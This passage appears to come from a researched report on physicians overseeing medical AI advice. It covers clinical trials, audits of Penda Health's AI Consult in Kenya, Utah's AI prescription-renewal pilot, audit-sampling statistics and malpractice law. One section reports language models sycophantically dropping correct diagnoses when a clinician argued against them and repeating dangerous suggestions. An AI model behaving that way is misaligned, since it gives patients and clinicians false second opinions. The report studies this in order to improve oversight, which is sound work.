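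Explanations have been less useful than warnings. Bokov and colleagues describe an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

### Good suggestions that physicians left out

Doctors accepted too much AI advice in the trials with planted errors, but too little in the randomised study that Wu and colleagues ran on the NOHARM cases. The participants were 101 fully qualified generalists in the United States, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote a plan for six cases that had originally prompted a primary care doctor to consult a specialist. For two cases, the physicians could use the internet and reference works but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use anything, including commercial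 medical AI tools. The order varied between physicians.

The automated grader that scored AI systems on NOHARM also scored the 606 plans. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The physicians still scored below leading models working alone.

Part of the reason is that many physicians hardly used the assistant they were given. Only 72 of the 101 sent it a message, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case when they used it. The difference in scores between physicians who used any AI and those who used none was larger than the difference between the assigned conditions. But the comparison between users and non-users wasn't randomised, and physicians who chose to use AI may have been better doctors or had easier cases. Sending more messages was not associated with higher scores.

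The chat transcripts also contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians did not include in their plans. Combining what the physicians wrote with everything GPT-5.4 suggested would have produced plans that scored higher than either alone.

Distrust of the AI is only one possible explanation for the omissions. Some physicians probably did read good suggestions and reject them, but others may have skimmed a long answer and missed them. Physicians may also have left out advice on follow-up or warning signs because they considered it obvious or somebody else's job. The grader often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it, so some of the counted omissions may not be real.

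Physicians made these omissions even though the missing item was on the screen. A doctor reviewing an incomplete AI answer has no such reminder. If physicians often leave out a recommendation they have just been shown, they seem unlikely to reliably notice when the AI leaves one out. The study did not test this directly, because it asked physicians to write a plan rather than find faults in one.

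### What happens when a doctor questions the model

A doctor who doubts a recommendation can ask the AI about it, but the wording of the question may change the answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. They tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. They simulated the doctor's input, without real doctors, by adding a written list of possible diagnoses and next steps to each case. They also told the model to do its own analysis.

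When models were given an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis, the share of their answers that listed this diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points. It fell by 5.4 points when the reasoning came from a doctor who had missed the diagnosis. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting was unaffected. Some of the gain from expert reasoning presumably came from copying the diagnosis, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge.

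Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had graded the misguided next steps by how much harm they could do. On average, a model repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs of the same case, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8%.

When the model had read the expert's list of next steps, the share of its answers that had at least three steps in common with the expert's rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. A doctor who includes a plan in the question may therefore get the same plan back, presented as the model's own analysis, and mistake it for a second opinion.

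Lopez and colleagues then had the simulated doctor argue with the model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time the doctor argued for it. But it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97.0% of the time when the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one, so its agreement was almost useless as a check. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on changed its diagnosis far less often, accepting about 27% of correct challenges and about 6% of wrong ones.

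An invented example shows how little a doctor can learn from such an argument. Suppose a model like GPT-5 is right in 60 cases out of 100. The doctor challenges it every time, correctly in the 40 cases where it is wrong and mistakenly in the 60 where it is right:

changes its answer when wrong = 0.27 × 40 ≈ 11

changes its answer when right = 0.06 × 60 ≈ 4

When the model changes its answer, the doctor can be fairly confident that the first answer was wrong, since it was wrong in 11 of the 15 cases where this happened. In the other 85 cases, the model's answer stayed the same and was right in only 56 (66%). That is barely better than its initial accuracy of 60%, so an unchanged answer shouldn't reassure anyone.

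All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before telling it what the doctor thinks, especially with models that agree easily. They also found that adding a statement like "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the doctor's input restored the lost accuracy in the three models they tested, though it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

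Asking the model first also carries a risk. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians in the Columbia study of skin disease deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. A doctor could reduce both risks by writing down a plan first, keeping it out of the chat, and then comparing it with the model's answer.

### Giving the physician a plan to approve

Google researchers have built a system in which a physician has to review the AI's plan before the patient sees it (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The system, g-AMIE, is a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, an experimental chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. g-AMIE asks the patient questions but may not offer a diagnosis or suggest treatment. A second program checks each message and removes any individual medical advice.

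After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, a proposed diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later opens these on one screen, next to the full transcript. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or arrange to follow up with the patient directly. Ten physicians helped design the screen.

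Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with two groups of humans doing the same job under the same restrictions, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. The test used 60 scenarios in which actors played patients and communicated by text. More experienced primary care physicians reviewed all the notes, and independent physicians judged the results without knowing which group had done the interview.

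g-AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the decisions after review were better too. The reviewing physicians preferred working with it. Reviewing its cases also took less time than a full consultation by a primary care physician, but the figures for full consultations came from earlier research, so this is a looser comparison than the others.

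Vedadi and colleagues warn that the test probably underestimates the clinicians. Doctors don't normally interview patients without being allowed to give advice. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to the arrangement. The results also don't show that the reviewers caught mistakes, because better drafts would have led to better final decisions even if the reviewers had approved every draft without reading it.

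The design of the review affects which mistake is easier to make. Physicians in Wu and colleagues' study had to copy good suggestions into their own plans, so any they overlooked were lost. With g-AMIE, suggestions stay in the plan, good or bad, unless the physician deletes them. Omissions are a problem with either design. An example note in Vedadi and colleagues' paper does not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and under their marking scheme this fell short of the standard of care.

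The transcript on the screen should help physicians catch errors of fact. If the woman with the bladder infection told the chatbot that she was pregnant and the note left this out, a physician could find the omission by reading the transcript. If the chatbot never asked, the physician would have to notice that the question was missing.

### Can a generalist review specialist advice?

The NOHARM results are discouraging for generalists who review specialist-level advice. A doctor who wouldn't have thought of a treatment has little basis for judging whether the AI was right to recommend it.

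Experienced doctors also struggle with difficult cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians chose how to support the circulation of patients with severe infections. Without AI advice, they picked the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). Because they missed the best treatment about half the time, these physicians couldn't assume the AI was wrong whenever they disagreed with it.

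A generalist can find some of the faults in the advice without solving the whole case. A family doctor can see that the patient reacted to a recommended drug last year, that the dose isn't adjusted for her kidney function, or that the plan requires weekly hospital visits she can't make. Many of these checks need only the patient's record and a reference text. For other questions, such as whether to give nivolumab again after a severe reaction, the generalist can ask a specialist, as the doctors in the original NOHARM cases did.

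A generalist's review therefore works better if the generalist can refer the question to someone more expert. In the ear study, doctors chose between the AI's diagnosis and their own, and junior residents who insisted on their own were usually wrong. Some of their doubts might have been useful if a professor had then reviewed the case.

### When the system is better than the reviewer

If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, one might object that the doctor's review can only make things worse. Chanda and colleagues published enough counts to test this on their 736 decisions:

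| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 87.5% |
| A perfect reviewer, who takes whichever of the two answers is right | 94.0% |

The objection is correct about what these physicians did. CORA's answers alone would have been right about five percentage points more often than the physicians' final answers. The ear doctors' final answers were also less accurate than the AI's. Results were similar in two trials of language models that Bokov and colleagues summarise, one on patient management by Goh and colleagues and one on diagnosis by Everett and colleagues. In both, doctors did better with AI than without it but did not clearly beat the AI working alone.

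But a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still correct some of its mistakes. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians' first answer was right in 48 of them. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. Even so, the physicians often knew the answer when CORA got it wrong, and better reviewing could raise accuracy from CORA's 87.5% to as much as 94.0%. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in treatment plans, where physicians and GPT-5.4 each included appropriate actions that the other had missed.

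These experiments also leave out the doctor's main advantage, which is access to information the AI lacks. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised trials of AI help with diagnosis have used written cases. In such cases the doctor and the AI usually have the same facts. In practice a doctor can examine the patient, remember how she responded to the last drug, or ask a question that the AI didn't.

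A doctor's reason for overruling the AI matters more than how often the doctor does it. Overruling improves on the AI only if the doctor is right in more of those cases than the AI. The ear doctors rejected the AI's answer based only on their own impression of the same photograph. They were right in 33 of 104 rejections, and the AI was right in about twice as many. A doctor who rejects nitrofurantoin because the patient's latest blood test shows failing kidneys, which the patient never mentioned to the chatbot, is much more likely to be right.

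## Audits of systems in use

Researchers have to examine the records of real patients to learn how often a doctor has a good reason to overrule an AI, and what happens to patients when the doctor accepts bad advice, because written cases can't show either. Nobody selected these patients for a test or tidied their notes, which may lack a temperature or a list of current drugs. The records can also show whether a clinician acted on unsafe advice. Tests on selected scenarios often leave this out. Kuria and colleagues, for instance, rated their newborn-care program's advice in 118 scenarios but did not check whether staff had followed it.

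### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and can diagnose and prescribe independently. In 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. When a clinician pressed it, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the notes from the visit and commented on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

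*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the advice that clinicians at 16 clinics received from the system between July and September 2024. Clinicians asked for advice in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (47%). The researchers drew a random sample of 1,500 consultations from those in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed kind of advice, keeping the mix of ages the same. They used 30 of these to train reviewers and excluded one routine follow-up visit, which left 1,469.

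Penda recruited the reviewers, 30 Kenyan doctors, through a public advertisement. They attended a half-day workshop and then scored the 30 training records. The researchers compared their scores with the consensus of four physicians on the research team, and all 30 doctors passed. Most of the remaining records had only one reviewer, but a second doctor independently rated a random 10% so the researchers could measure agreement. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that some variability persisted despite the training.

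The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%, 95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%). They rated the safety concern as major in 37 cases and minor in 78. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major ratings. The most common problems were unsuitable drugs (54 cases) and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37 cases).

The same reviewers judged that all but 14 of the 1,469 responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines, so a check against guidelines would have missed at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses.

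Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. Penda's quality team then checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no harm to patients from the advice, but the check could only find harm that had reached Penda's records.

The researchers counted clinicians as following 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This comparison may overstate how readily clinicians accepted harmful advice. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the major cases and found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who ignored the AI would leave that treatment in the notes and appear to have followed harmful advice, whereas clinicians had to change something to be counted as following beneficial advice.

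Reviewers also had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' own notes, as written before the AI gave advice. In 362 cases, the AI gave helpful guidance about such a problem, but the clinician did not act on it.

### A trial of warnings in Nairobi

Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult in January 2025. It runs in the background, checks the clinician's decisions at each stage of a visit, and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule, so the clinician has to judge whether the warning is right.

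*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without these warnings at 15 clinics. At each clinic, Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians to have access. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main study period, and its error rates are approximate because they were calculated back from the published reductions.

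| Aspect of the visit | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 0.22 |

The physicians agreed poorly about what was an error, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

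The benefit also depended on management. In the first month, clinicians with the AI left a red light unresolved in almost as many visits as those without it, for whom the AI ran in the background without showing its results. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The AI group's share of visits with an unresolved red light fell to 20%, compared with about 40% in the other group.

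Fewer errors did not clearly lead to better outcomes. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. Agweyu and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that a controlled trial was under way in Kenya, which should provide better evidence on treatment success and safety.

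### What a clean audit rules out

Penda's own quality team had audited the first version of AI Consult soon after Penda introduced it. The team reviewed 100 random cases, had enough information to rate 99, and found no unsafe advice.

A clean audit limits how common errors can be, but doesn't show that there are none. Suppose a share p of all answers contains a severe error. The chance that n random answers are all free of such errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

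(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the following limits:

| Reviews with no severe error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 250 clean reviews, up to 12 in every 1,000 answers could still contain a severe error.

Agweyu and colleagues later found a rate of 7.8%, well above the 3.0% limit from Penda's audit. The gap is probably not due to luck, because if 7.8% of answers had been harmful by the standard of Penda's team, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000. The tool may have changed since Penda's audit, but the reviewers also defined harm differently. Penda's team gave each answer a single score from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), while Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers counted failure to mention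 a critical diagnosis as harm. Their rate for major concerns alone, 2.5%, is compatible with Penda's result.

The formula allows for bad luck in choosing cases, but assumes that reviewers recognise every severe error they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles:

p ≈ 3 / (250 × 0.5) = 2.4%

Clinicians at least partly followed 67 harmful recommendations, and Penda found no injured patients. By the same calculation, up to about 4% of such recommendations could still injure someone.

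### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah plans to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state can suspend some of its rules for companies that test new uses of AI. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that offers a medical chatbot, and the program started in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The patient photographs the label or bottle, and the AI looks up the latest prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms and recent blood tests.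 It must send complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

Physicians check fewer renewals as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

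The agreement lists several measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score the AI must reach before physicians review less.

The list of permitted drugs has more than 170 entries, including vitamin D, the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. The first 250 patients would average fewer than two per drug. Even if physicians found no severe errors among them, the 1.2% limit would apply only to the overall mix of renewals, and there would be almost no evidence about flecainide. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report that Doctronic requires physicians to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would be a much stronger check than the one in the agreement.

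Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI sent the other 28% to a physician, as TechTarget reports. Without review, the AI would therefore have renewed a prescription against a physician's judgement in about 6.5% of all cases:

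0.72 × 0.09 ≈ 0.065

Many of these disagreements may have been trivial, and the AI may have been right in some. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the program, states that none of the disagreements reported by then carried more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But the sample was small, and the reviewing physicians work with Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review.

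The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill during the first phase. The state declined to suspend the program, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*

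In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. Such access would affect the quality of the audit as well as the AI's decisions. If the reviewing physician sees only what the chatbot has collected, both will lack any abnormal kidney test result that the patient forgot to mention.

In July, physicians were still reviewing every refill, but Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

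### Which errors each method misses

Once physicians stop reading every answer, someone has to decide which ones they read. They can read a random sample, answers that a program has flagged, or cases in which somebody has reported a problem.

Suppose an AI system gives 10,000 answers, 20 of which contain a severe error. Assume that physicians recognise every error they read, and that one severe error in ten causes harm that somebody notices and reports. Assume also that the flagging program has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, the same as the invented filter for the hospital's chatbot.

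| Method | Answers read | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% sample | 500 | About 1 |
| Review of flagged answers | About 1,010 | 12 |
| Incident reports | Only the reported cases | 2 |

Of these methods, random sampling finds the fewest errors, but it is the only one that gives a fair estimate of how common they are. Its precision depends on the number of answers physicians read, and hardly on the percentage. If they read 5% of 1,000 renewals and find no errors in those 50, the error rate could still be almost 6%. If they read 5% of 20,000 and find no errors in those 1,000, the rate could be no higher than 0.3%.

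Reviewing only flagged answers misses any errors the flagging program fails to detect. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red light for treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green one. The rate of errors in ordering tests did not clearly differ by colour. Judging from the published confidence intervals, visits with a red light contained only about a quarter of all treatment errors.

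Those were clinicians' errors, but a program that flags an AI's errors faces the same trade-off. Penda kept red lights for the most serious problems because clinicians start to ignore warnings when there are too many.

Incident reports cover every patient and can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. At Penda, any member of staff can file one, even for an error that did no harm. Doctronic must tell the state about complaints and any harm from a renewal that it learns of. But someone has to notice the problem and connect it to the advice. A patient who bleeds after the AI renews a blood thinner may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic. Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers found 67 cases of clinicians following harmful advice. Penda found no resulting harm in any of them, so reports of harm alone would not have revealed the problem.

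All three methods are weak at finding omissions. If a chatbot never asks the woman with the bladder infection whether she has a fever, a physician who reads the note may assume she has none, and a flagging program may treat the note as if she had none. An incident report would follow only if the infection reached her kidneys and somebody realised the chatbot should have asked.

### Missing patients and improved notes

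Following up patients can reveal mistakes that aren't visible in the notes, but Penda reached only 39% of the patients in its study by telephone. Among those it reached, the AI group did slightly better, by 0.5 percentage points. If the AI group did worse by just 0.3 points among the patients Penda didn't reach, the overall difference would disappear:

0.39 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61 × 0.3

The patients who don't answer may be the ones who matter most for safety, because someone who gets much worse may be in hospital, or may have lost confidence in the clinic and gone elsewhere. Nothing suggests that this happened.

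AI advice can also change the notes that auditors later rely on. The physicians in Korom and colleagues' study judged care from clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to record missing details such as vital signs. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but began writing down the answers only after a warning, the notes would improve without any change in care. Some of the drop in history-taking errors, the largest drop among the four types of error, could be due to better notes. Penda also scored clinicians on how many visits ended with a red light, which gave them a reason to edit a note until the light went away.

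Automated evaluators might be especially prone to overrating AI-assisted care. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits and found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians found a 12.7% reduction. AI Consult ran on another OpenAI model, so GPT-4.1 may have favoured notes that followed AI Consult's suggestions. But GPT-4.1 also rated far more visits than the physicians did, so it may have been better at detecting a real effect.

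Bad advice can also make an error harder to find. If the AI suggests the wrong diagnosis and the clinician then records mainly the symptoms that fit it, the note will look convincing to a later reviewer. To guard against this, a clinic can save the note written before the advice, the advice itself and the final note. Agweyu and colleagues had all three, so their reviewers could see which changes matched the AI's suggestions. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether a clinician would have made the same change anyway.

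### Reviewing everything or a sample

Only a review of every answer before anyone acts on it can protect every patient, and it works only if the reviewers read carefully. Checking 10,000 answers for two minutes each would take 333 hours. Checking 500 of them for 20 minutes each would take half as long and give reviewers time to open the patient's record or ask a colleague. If 20 of the 10,000 answers contained severe errors and the hurried reviewers caught half, they would stop 10. The reviewers who checked 500 answers carefully would find about one, possibly too late to help that patient, but would have a much better idea of how good the advice was.

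Reviewers may also become less careful when the advice is nearly always right. A physician who agrees with nine recommendations out of ten has little reason to expect a problem with the next one, and this is when automation bias is most harmful. As a precaution, auditors could add a few known errors to the cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

Whether sampling is enough depends on how quickly an error causes harm and whether anyone can undo that harm. If the AI wrongly renews a cholesterol drug, a physician who notices a week later can call the patient, usually before much harm is done. A wrong renewal of flecainide may do serious harm within that week. If a chatbot tells someone with bleeding around the brain to lie down, any later review is too late. Utah's agreement uses the same review schedule for every drug on the list, although the AI must refer complicated cases. A safer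 schedule would keep physicians checking renewals of the riskiest drugs before they are issued and move to sampling sooner for vitamin D.

A clean record also applies only to the version that physicians reviewed. Penda replaced the first version of AI Consult within a year. If Doctronic changed its model after 1,250 clean reviews, the 0.24% limit would not apply to the new model. With 1,000 renewals a month and a 5% sample, physicians would need five months to review another 250 renewals.

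## What the law requires of whoever reviews the advice

Utah's plan for automatic prescription renewals is unusual because most laws on medical AI leave the checking to a licensed professional. The main reasons for relying on professionals are that they are trained and that somebody must be accountable. Few of these laws are based on evidence of how many errors professionals catch.

### How courts define the standard of care

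A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. If the doctor followed a chatbot's recommendation, the court judges the doctor's decision to follow it, not the chatbot. A doctor isn't negligent for accepting bad advice if a reasonably competent doctor would have accepted it too, but can be negligent for rejecting good advice.

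American courts have traditionally defined the standard of care by custom. Case law quoted in *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) refers to the "customary and proper methods of diagnosis or treatment" in the doctor's branch of the profession. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes this as a privilege that only professionals have, since they set their own legal standard. Under this test, a doctor who approved a chatbot's advice to take nitrofurantoin for five days would meet the standard wherever doctors customarily prescribe five days, even if three days work as well.

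English courts use a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice accepted as proper by "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art", even if other doctors disagree. John Bolam had suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge explained the test to the jury, which found for the hospital.

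The Bolam test is easier to satisfy than most of the panels that rate AI advice. When the MYCIN experts split evenly over the program's choice of penicillin alone for meningitis, the program did not get a majority, but a doctor who had made the same choice could have called four respected specialists in his defence.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) set a limit on this. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that judges may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, but expected this to be rare. The case concerned a two-year-old boy who suffered brain damage after his breathing failed. No doctor had come when the nurses called for help, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube in his windpipe before his breathing failed. The court accepted the opinion that favoured the hospital.

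American law may be moving away from custom as well. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. Courts often follow these summaries of legal rules but don't have to. Section 5 defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that, under this definition, custom still counts as evidence of reasonable care but is no longer conclusive.

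In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) add that juries can sometimes override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards. The restatement also gives clinical guidelines a larger role, but leaves open how courts should treat guidelines of uneven quality. Aaron and colleagues expect states to adopt the restatement at different times and to different degrees, and they expect many courts to keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

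The difference between custom and competence could matter more as doctors use AI more. If most doctors accepted a chatbot's recommendations without much checking, a court that went strictly by custom might have to treat that as good enough. Under Bolitho or the new restatement, a court could still find that the whole profession was checking too little.

### Why courts need experts

Jurors usually don't know what a competent doctor would have done, so American courts generally require a patient suing for malpractice to present an expert witness who can explain the standard of care and how the doctor fell short of it. Many states also require the expert to work in the doctor's field or a similar one. Without a suitable expert, the patient normally loses before a jury hears the case.

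Courts make an exception for errors within common knowledge. A juror doesn't need an expert to see that a surgeon should not leave a sponge inside a patient or operate on the wrong leg. Courts apply the exception narrowly because most medical decisions involve some judgement.

The same distinction applies to errors in AI advice. If the woman with the bladder infection had written that she was allergic to trimethoprim, and a doctor had approved a message telling her to take it, a jury could probably recognise the mistake without an expert. It would need an expert to decide whether the doctor should have noticed that the chatbot never asked about fever, or whether five days of nitrofurantoin was too long.

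Expert testimony doesn't remove the problem, because each side hires its own experts and the jurors have to choose between them. Given how often the MYCIN experts disagreed, both sides could often find an expert who sincerely agreed with them. Jurors may then decide partly by how careful the doctor seems to have been.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether doctors who follow unusual AI advice would face harsher verdicts, as some legal scholars had predicted. A nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults took part, and each person read one of four stories. In each story, an AI advised a doctor to give either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, the doctor either followed or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

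Participants then judged whether most physicians, and a reasonable physician, could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, they judged doctors who followed it more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard dose were not similarly protected, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

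Jurors therefore seem to give weight to both accepted practice and the AI's advice, so a doctor is safest when the two agree. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports a related argument that the law makes it safest for doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. But AI used only in this way can't improve a doctor's decisions.

The result is also awkward for anyone who relies on doctors to check AI advice. A doctor who notices that the advice departs from accepted practice and gives the standard treatment instead has done what a reviewer should do, but jurors may give the doctor little credit for it if the patient is harmed anyway.

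A later study, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, gave 1,334 American adults a story in which a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each story had five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. Participants blamed the radiologist more when the AI had found the abnormality. In that situation, 72.9% decided against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* by AZmed, which sells such software. Bernstein told Brown that missing something the AI caught could be legally worse than missing it without AI (Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025)).

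Some versions also gave the AI's error rates, meaning the share of its alarms that are false and the share of its all-clears that are wrong. 2 Minute Medicine reports that participants who had these figures were less likely to side with the patient. The figures can make a radiologist's disagreement with the AI look more reasonable. If nine out of ten alarms were false, for example, a radiologist who dismissed one would usually be right.

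Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment published in Nature Health in March 2026. Nearly 300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who used AI and missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

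The second review found nothing and did not help the patient. The jurors presumably took it as a sign of care, which is fair to consider when judging negligence. But hospitals may add a second review because it looks good in court, whether or not it catches errors. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and one of the researchers, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such findings when deciding which workflow their doctors should follow and whether to settle a case.

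Mock jurors in these studies read a short scenario and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, get instructions from a judge and discuss the case. The percentages therefore don't predict how often doctors would lose in court, and the differences between versions of a scenario are more informative.

### The American exemption for advice that a professional can check

Malpractice law applies only after someone is hurt. Device regulation can apply before a product reaches anyone, and in the United States it depends partly on who will check the product's advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. A law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that gives advice to clinicians. The agency's current guidance on this exemption is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*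 (2026). Exempt software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

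The fourth condition in effect replaces the FDA's check with the professional's. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it produces its recommendations and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. For the bladder infection, a good program would name the guideline and its date, show the eGFR it had used, and warn the doctor that nobody had entered whether the woman was pregnant.

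Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA connects this to automation bias, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. A program that estimates the risk of a heart attack over the coming years may escape regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined the cutoff between the two.

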